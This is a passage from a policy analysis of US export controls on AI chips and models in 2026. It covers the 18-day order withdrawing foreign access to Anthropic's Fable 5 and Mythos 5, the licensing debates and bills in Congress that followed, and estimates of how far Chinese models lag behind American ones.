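To cover the engineer's contract summary, the department would have to treat use of the model as an export. BIS had long held that the EAR did not cover such remote use, and Rozenshtein sees that position as the reason the House passed the Remote Access Security Act.

The department might argue that using a model amounts to a release because the model can be distilled from its outputs. The essay answers this well with a comparison to object code. An expert can often reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, though slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a single conversation one. And if use is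 not a release, the department had no authority over foreigners using the models inside the United States.

Other legal routes were no easier. ECCN 4E091, the unenforced control on model weights, did not restrict use through an API. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many financial sanctions, gives the President wider powers, which the Treasury already uses to deny some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of the Act to restrict "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

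### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which employs developers in Canada, makes litigation software and was building Fable 5 into its products. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company lost the access it had contracted for. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, that the government was wrongly treating such access as a release, and that Fable's answers were informational materials.

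Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The legal questions remain open. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful, and a customer that has its service back has less reason to keep paying lawyers. The department can use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

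### A voluntary framework and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had set out a gentler approach in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

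The order describes this framework as voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a major developer could decline to take part, and that sensitive details about models would accumulate in government computers, where spies might try to steal them.

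The letter of 12 June made it much less likely that a developer would decline a government request. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was acting at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

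Agencies did not finish the framework until early August, and the administration did not publish it. OpenAI had therefore waited for permission under a system that did not yet have rules. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

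Critics therefore call this licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It worries about two hypothetical abuses, in which a president favours a company his family has invested in, or gives one party's campaign early access to a new model and denies it to the other. It also accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

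The comparison is largely fair. OpenAI waited for approval, as it would have done under a licensing law, but it had no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to challenge in court. The administration can answer that OpenAI agreed to wait and that the delay lasted less than two weeks. That answer is less convincing because OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market.

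The treatment of GPT-5.6 weakens the view that the June order was meant to punish Anthropic. Some observers held that view because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as a sign that the policy would apply across the industry. Hostility may still explain why Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties while OpenAI received a request, though according to Sacks, Anthropic had received a request first.

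In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the State Department and the White House, credited the administration with recognising that powerful models need regulation. But he thought its improvised approach could frighten investors, because any developer of a strong model might expect a similar letter as soon as someone found a fault. He also thought the approach would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models. If the government would not tolerate a narrow bypass of Fable 5, he could not see how it would permit anyone to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

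### Release plans and nationality checks

American developers now have to allow time for the government in their release plans. A company that uses the full 30 days and then gives trusted partners two weeks to repair their systems would release its model to the public more than six weeks after it was ready. Anthropic has promised staff to work beside government testers during these periods. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House's SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

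Another order like that of 12 June would be less disruptive if developers could tell which users it covered. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls based on nationality. These would be hard to build. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. It did not apply to US permanent residents, so a foreign passport would not always show whether a user was covered.

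Such checks would also miss many people on a large service. If a service had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, a check that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of the foreign nationals would still let 50,000 through, and each could be a violation. A developer facing criminal penalties might well decide to shut the model down again. Checks are more practical for a product like Mythos 5, where the developer deals with a limited number of organisations that already know their employees' status.

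### Customers that lose a model

Companies that build products on a single model had mostly planned for outages of a few hours. Spencer Fane notes that the June suspension was too long for the usual service credits but perhaps too short for a customer to end its contract. The firm recommends contract clauses that set out who pays when a government withdraws a model and how quickly the supplier must move to another one. It also suggests requiring suppliers to demonstrate that they can switch and to disclose any threatened export control.

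A fallback model also limits the security risk. According to InfoQ, Mythos had found 23,019 software problems, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Defenders who lose such a tool fix their systems more slowly. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had set back US allies' cyber capabilities.

The power-grid example shows how much a short interruption can matter. In the version with diverted chips, the attacker had a 20 per cent chance of needing 100 days to get ready, a 30 per cent chance of needing 200 and a 50 per cent chance of needing 500. Suppose an electricity company starts at the same time and needs 190 days to repair its software with Mythos 5.

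| What happens to the electricity company | Days to finish repairs | Chance of finishing before the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps Mythos 5 throughout | 190 | 80% |
| It loses Mythos 5 for 18 days and stops work | 208 | 50% |
| It loses Mythos 5 for 18 days and continues at half speed with a weaker model | 199 | 80% |

The effect is so large only because 190 days is close to one of the attacker's possible dates. A company that needed 300 days would have the same chance with or without the interruption. But defenders don't know the attacker's schedule, so they can't tell in advance whether an 18-day delay will matter. An analyst who counts the harm a withdrawal might prevent should also count this delay.

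Fable 5's users had less security work to lose, because the model's classifiers already blocked much of it. Anthropic's other models also stayed available in June. A later order could cover several models or several developers, and then a second American supplier would be no protection.

### Foreign governments' dependence on American models

The episode showed governments outside the United States that a letter from Washington could cut off a tool their own agencies and companies used. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the order made no exception for its British staff. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, argued that decisions about who may use these models were quietly moving out of open politics. McGuire pointed out that Canadians could not use the models while, in his view, loopholes still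 allowed China to get the chips used to make them.

Withdrawing the order did not fully remove this dependence. On 30 June, just after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about when its international partners in Project Glasswing could have Mythos 5. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy (2026), writing from India, connects the American framework with AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on another government's permission.

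A foreign government that wants more independence can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where a US order cannot shut it off. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a ministry would have to weigh their lag behind American models, and any distrust of their origin, against the risk of losing access to an American model without warning. The June order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave buyers a concrete reason to consider Chinese models, a choice American policy otherwise tries to discourage.

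### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering three proposals to replace improvised letters with a system set by law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status | Distinctive features |
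|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte | introduced in July, since revised by Trahan | independent evaluation; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | introduced | government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

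Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would formalize what the administration already does. Under such a law, Anthropic and the government would have had to settle their differences before 9 June, when no customer yet depended on Fable 5. But approval before release might not have prevented the June dispute, because the US government had taken part in testing Fable 5 and the bypass still came to light only after the launch. A regulator would therefore still need the power to act after release, with rules about evidence and timing.

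The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside evaluators. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of independent verifiers could keep up with the technology, and that fixed rules could not. In June, a verifier accepted by both sides might have tested whether weaker models could reproduce Fable 5's results. But competition could tempt verifiers to go easy on the developers that pay them, so the regulator would have to check the verifiers' work.

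Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The Act would place evaluators inside the companies, so officials would not have to rely on a report from Amazon to learn of a fault. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given that Anthropic went from calling such a model too dangerous for the public to releasing it in under three months.

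A new regulator would not by itself take away BIS's power to send is-informed letters. Unless Congress also limits that power, a future commerce secretary who found the statutory process too slow could go back to the 2018 Act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The second point is weaker evidence against the bill, because the government blocked two models in June with a letter that gave no reasons, and almost any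 law that required evidence or a hearing would make blocking harder than that.

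## How the cases differ, and how threat assessments count them

The table sets the eight cases side by side as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What the US controls | Legal form | Status | Main change to products | Main change to assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 and H20 | chip speed, links and density | published thresholds, then a notice to Nvidia | thresholds in force; H20 needs a licence | three slower chips for China | training becomes harder, running models much less so |
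| H200 | sales of stronger chips to China | BIS rule with licence conditions | in force; Nvidia has stopped selling | none | deliveries matter more than approvals |
| Huawei and DeepSeek | chipmaking tools, memory, dealings with Huawei | BIS rules, Entity List, allied rules | in force | many weak chips in one machine; thriftier models | Chinese supply counts, but is small |
| Megaspeed | resale of chips to China | prosecutions, Entity List | in force; charges unproved | monitoring software for some customers | an actor's chips become a range |
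| Remote access | chips for data centres with large Chinese tenants | interim final rule | in force; open for comment | tenant checks, loan clauses | large rentals become harder, small ones remain |
| Chip Security Act | checks on where exported chips are | bill, now in the defence bill | proposed | firmware checks or audits | earlier warning of diversion |
| AI Diffusion Rule | chips worldwide, unpublished weights | interim final rule | mostly repealed, never enforced | few | theft of weights becomes a route to model |
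| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | all foreign access to two models | letter to one company | lifted after 18 days | a stricter classifier, staged releases | defenders can lose their tools |

Published thresholds led to the most new products, because they gave Nvidia a number to design to. The government's notices to individual companies worked faster but gave them nothing to design for. Nvidia wrote off its H20 stock in 2025, and Anthropic shut down two models before it could build a fix.

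Congress has not passed a dedicated statute for any of these controls, so BIS can rewrite the rules in force as quickly as it issued them. The government has often changed its policy. It reversed the H20 ban after about three months, gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule after four, and withdrew the June order after 18 days. Analysts looking several years ahead should treat the control itself as uncertain. If a rule has a 20 per cent chance of being loosened each year, the chance that it survives five years intact is 0.8^5, or about a third.

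### What US intelligence agencies and Congress count

In their unclassified Annual Threat Assessment for Congress, published in March 2026, the US intelligence agencies call China the "most capable competitor" in AI and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They list China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as cyber threats, along with ransomware groups and politically motivated hackers. The agencies also recognise that the most advanced AI research depends on advanced chips.

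The agencies do not consider export controls on AI chips in their reasoning. They mention export controls only twice, both times about Russia. They judge that Moscow will probably withstand the controls and sanctions, and they list the harms to Russia, including budget deficits and a deeper dependence on China. The public assessment contains no similar judgment about Chinese AI, though one would be very useful.

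One reason may be that the agencies concentrate on threats in the coming year, while chip controls take several years to have their full effect. The agencies also tell policymakers more in classified settings.

The agencies write in the assessment that foreign cyber actors can already disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in the United States. The power-grid example has so far left out this existing ability. Suppose the intelligence service in the example has a 25 per cent chance of causing a blackout with its existing tools, and a good AI model would raise that to 40 per cent. Earlier, the company working for the service had a 53 per cent chance of getting such a model by some route, or 34 per cent if chip controls closed off training altogether. The controls would then lower the chance of a blackout from 33 to 30 per cent, a reduction of about a tenth, even though they reduce the chance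 of getting the model by more than a third.

Members of Congress have recently focused on a different danger. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which it found were already widely used across the American economy. The chairmen compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and that Congress later paid to remove. In this account, the threat actor is the Chinese state, and it reaches the American economy through models that customers freely choose.

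Chip controls do not block that route. The committee's recommendation headings cover an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction and working with allies, but none mentions chips. Chip controls might add to this danger by making open release more attractive to Chinese developers.

### What CAISI measures

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the same department as BIS. It measures the gap between American and Chinese models that BIS's controls are partly meant to preserve. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. The method comes from the study of school exams, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions:

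chance of solving a task = σ(model's capability − task's difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI then rescales the results so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

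DeepSeek's technical paper conceded a smaller lag of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public test of software repairs, CAISI gave V4 Pro 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 81 per cent. On a private test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its answers by accident, so the private result is probably more reliable.

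A newer Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June 2026, comparable to American models from December 2025 in overall ability and from February 2026 in cyberattacks. That makes the lag six months overall and four months for cyberattacks.

Neither evaluation describes a particular attacker. In a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI instead identified risks to application developers, consumers and US national security. The tests of GLM-5.2 imply an attacker who can type a request or download a file. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI adds that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

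Neither evaluation mentions export controls. CAISI's background on Z.ai covers its founding, share listing and revenue, but not its place on a US blacklist or the chips it trained on. The evaluations therefore help measure the gap, but they don't help determine whether the controls caused it.

CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it matters for a risk assessment that an ordinary criminal would use the public versions, which block many dangerous requests. For that person, a Chinese open-weight model that trails by six months may already be the most useful one available.

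In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a new model from Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for leading American models. The same month, the British institute put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The two findings are compatible if American models had improved very quickly in the preceding months, since a large difference in scores could then correspond to a short lag.

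### The international report and the developers' frameworks

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than a hundred experts, covers a wider range of risks. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The actors include criminals, people who want to make weapons and groups linked to states, though malfunctions can occur without a hostile actor.

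The report summarises evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments. It treats computing power as a cause of AI progress, but its categories are defined by the kind of harm, not by which country owns the chips. An analyst can use its descriptions of harm, but needs another source to estimate how an export control changes the likelihood of those harms.

The leading developers' safety frameworks specify actors more precisely, because each company has to decide when a model needs stronger protection. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's May 2025 policy set one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and a higher one at models that could substantially strengthen a moderately resourced state programme. The lower level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covers novices, and its higher level includes experts developing a new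 kind of threat. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to actors with low to medium resources.

None of these thresholds depends on export controls or on how many chips the actor owns. Even Anthropic, which has campaigned for chip controls, leaves them out of its thresholds. This makes sense for misuse through a developer's own service, because the customer's questions run on the developer's chips. A terrorist group could pay for access with a stolen credit card and would need no hardware beyond a laptop.

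Stolen weights differ because the thief must supply the chips to run them. A framework could reasonably rate the theft of a very large model as less dangerous if the likely thief could run only a few copies, but the developers don't do this. Their approach is cautious, since a dozen good chips can run one copy of even a very large model, and few export controls can stop someone from getting that many.

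Export controls could still indirectly affect one of these frameworks, OpenAI's, which lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. If the controls keep Chinese open-weight models behind for longer, OpenAI will have grounds to use that clause less often.

### Nvidia's warnings to investors

Nvidia must tell investors in its annual reports what could harm its business, and the reports prominently list export controls as a source of harm rather than a protection. The harm could come from the US government, which may tighten the rules at short notice, from the Chinese government, which may discourage purchases, and from competitors who gain the customers Nvidia loses. Nvidia has also warned that shifting controls may lead customers outside China to design their products without American chips.

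Investors can learn from these warnings how a rule might affect sales, as the $4.5 billion H20 charge later showed. The warnings include no estimate of the chance that a buyer will use the chips in an attack, and securities law does not require one. Nvidia's sales figures are more useful to a security analyst. The company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, so its reported sales to China are better evidence than a count of approved licences.

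### Turning a compute gap into years

Since these assessments mostly leave out chips, analysts who want to know what the controls achieve often do their own calculation. They begin with the gap in computing power and convert it into time. Suppose the leader has k times as much computing power as the follower, and both grow g-fold each year. After t years the follower has g^t times its present amount. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t equals k, which gives

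lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, a 14-fold gap. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 14-fold gap equals a lag of about 2.9 years (ln 14 ÷ ln 2.5).

Measurements of the models themselves give a much shorter lag. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It compares them on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

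The gap in points leads to a similar estimate. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, according to Epoch AI. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress. A 2.9-year lag would mean a gap of about 40 points, five times what Epoch AI found.

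Epoch AI also measured the lag of open-weight models directly and got four months. The two estimates would agree if the leading score had risen by about 24 points a year during 2026, so faster American progress this year may explain part of the difference.

The gap is even smaller on other measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" in 2026, with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). These results depend heavily on the choice of tests, but none of these measures puts Chinese models anywhere near three years behind.

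### Why the two answers differ

The first error is to treat a comparison of two sites as a comparison of two countries. Horinger holds only a small part of China's chips, and no count of Chinese sites includes the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. For whole countries, the website *US vs China* cites an Epoch AI count from March 2025 of about 850,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China. This ratio of 7.7 implies a lag of 2.2 years. The count is old and covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI clusters, so the true ratio could be quite different.

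Individual developers train models, and each uses only part of its country's chips. Suppose the leading American developer uses 10 per cent of American computing power to train its best model, because competitors and paying customers use the rest. If the leading Chinese developer uses 40 per cent of China's, a 14-fold gap between the countries shrinks to a 3.5-fold gap between the two training runs.

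The formula also leaves out better methods. If developers learn each year to get the same result with a third of the computation, the follower's effective computing power grows by 2.5 × 3, or 7.5-fold a year. It then reaches the leader's present ability much sooner:

| Assumption | Gap | Effective growth per year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| two sites, chips only | 14 | 2.5 | 2.9 years |
| known clusters in two countries, chips only | 7.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 years |
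| two sites, with better methods | 14 | 7.5 | 1.3 years |
| two developers, with better methods | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 months |

The last row comes close to the measured lag only because of the shares and rate of improvement chosen for the example. Other choices would give four months or a year. The table is a reason to distrust the 2.9-year figure, but it doesn't prove which inputs are right.

Followers can also read what the leader publishes and distil its models, advantages that chip counts don't include. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on cyberattacks than its general reputation would suggest. One plausible reason is that American developers block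 many answers about exploits, so a distiller has fewer to learn from.

Evaluators mostly compare released models, so the measured lag understates the lead of a laboratory that has a stronger model in private. Anthropic, for example, withheld its first Mythos model from the public in the spring of 2026. CFR thinks the actual gap may be widening as American developers use AI to speed up their own research.

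An index score measures one copy of a model. A country with 14 times the computing power can run about 14 times as many copies of similar models, even if its best model is only seven months ahead. For an attack on many systems at once, the number of copies may matter more than the seven-month lead. An assessment that reports only the lead or only the difference in computing power will mislead some readers.

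### A lead as time to regulate

A lead of some months is valuable only if somebody uses it. In a June 2026 interview with Schneider, the former official Chris McGuire argued that a lead gives a government room to regulate AI at home, a benefit that does not depend on winning a contest with China. He said such regulation is hard, and a government that misjudges a rule will slow its own developers down. A country far ahead can take its time and survive a few mistakes, while one only just ahead has to improvise, as he thought the United States did with the June order against Anthropic.

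He compared a government without a lead to a student who starts the homework the night before. He based his sense of the time needed on his own experience. The Biden administration had spent a year discussing the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt only with the international side of the problem.

By that standard, the seven-month lead is too short. One rule took a year, and most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. McGuire could reply that this supports stricter controls. It also means that controls that add only a month or two to the lead will not give Congress time to finish much.

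The lead may also be shorter than he assumed. In the same interview he guessed that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos in about eight months. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot AI's model had matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model finished the institute's hardest range, so the match is not complete. But Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, so anyone could download a model that did about as well on those tests as one covered by the June order.

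Even a short lead can leave time for a measure more modest than a law. Six weeks of government testing and repairs by trusted partners before each public release would use up roughly a fifth of a seven-month lead. The delay does not accumulate from one model to the next, as long as developers keep working during the wait and every release moves back by the same six weeks.

### The reply that controls intensify the race

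Critics answer that controls shorten the time available, because the targeted country will hurry. They expect its government to spend more on chips and models, trust its rival less and have less interest in a joint safety agreement. Developers on both sides may then skip precautions to avoid falling behind.

The U.S. Intelligence Community gives this view some support. It writes that America's lead in AI is driving other powers to build competing systems, that China is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI, and that Beijing has long seen American policy as a coordinated attempt to contain it. But the agencies attribute the competition to the American lead, not to export controls. If a lead is enough to provoke rivals, they would react the same way if the United States had got ahead through research alone. The agencies also do not address whether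 Chinese developers have cut back on safety testing.

China may also be building its own controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). Brand and Lambert found the alarm about the proposal overblown, since the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. The proposal's main purpose may be to stop foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese start-ups. It is therefore weak evidence of retaliation, though it would give Beijing a legal tool it could tighten later.

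A narrow gap between US and Chinese models can also raise tension. By July 2026 Chinese models were only a few months behind, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that their progress had prompted new threats from the Trump administration. Dropping the controls would probably narrow the gap further, and it is far from clear that this would reassure US officials.

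How much the reply weakens McGuire's argument depends on how strongly China can respond. The two developers in the table have a 3.5-fold gap in computing power. If the controls led the Chinese developer to triple its computing power each year while the American developer's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the gap would shrink to about twofold in three years, and the lag would fall from about seven months to four.

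Money alone will not produce that faster growth while foreign controls restrict lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. The race argument is therefore a stronger objection to the ban on finished chips than to the controls on these machines and memory.
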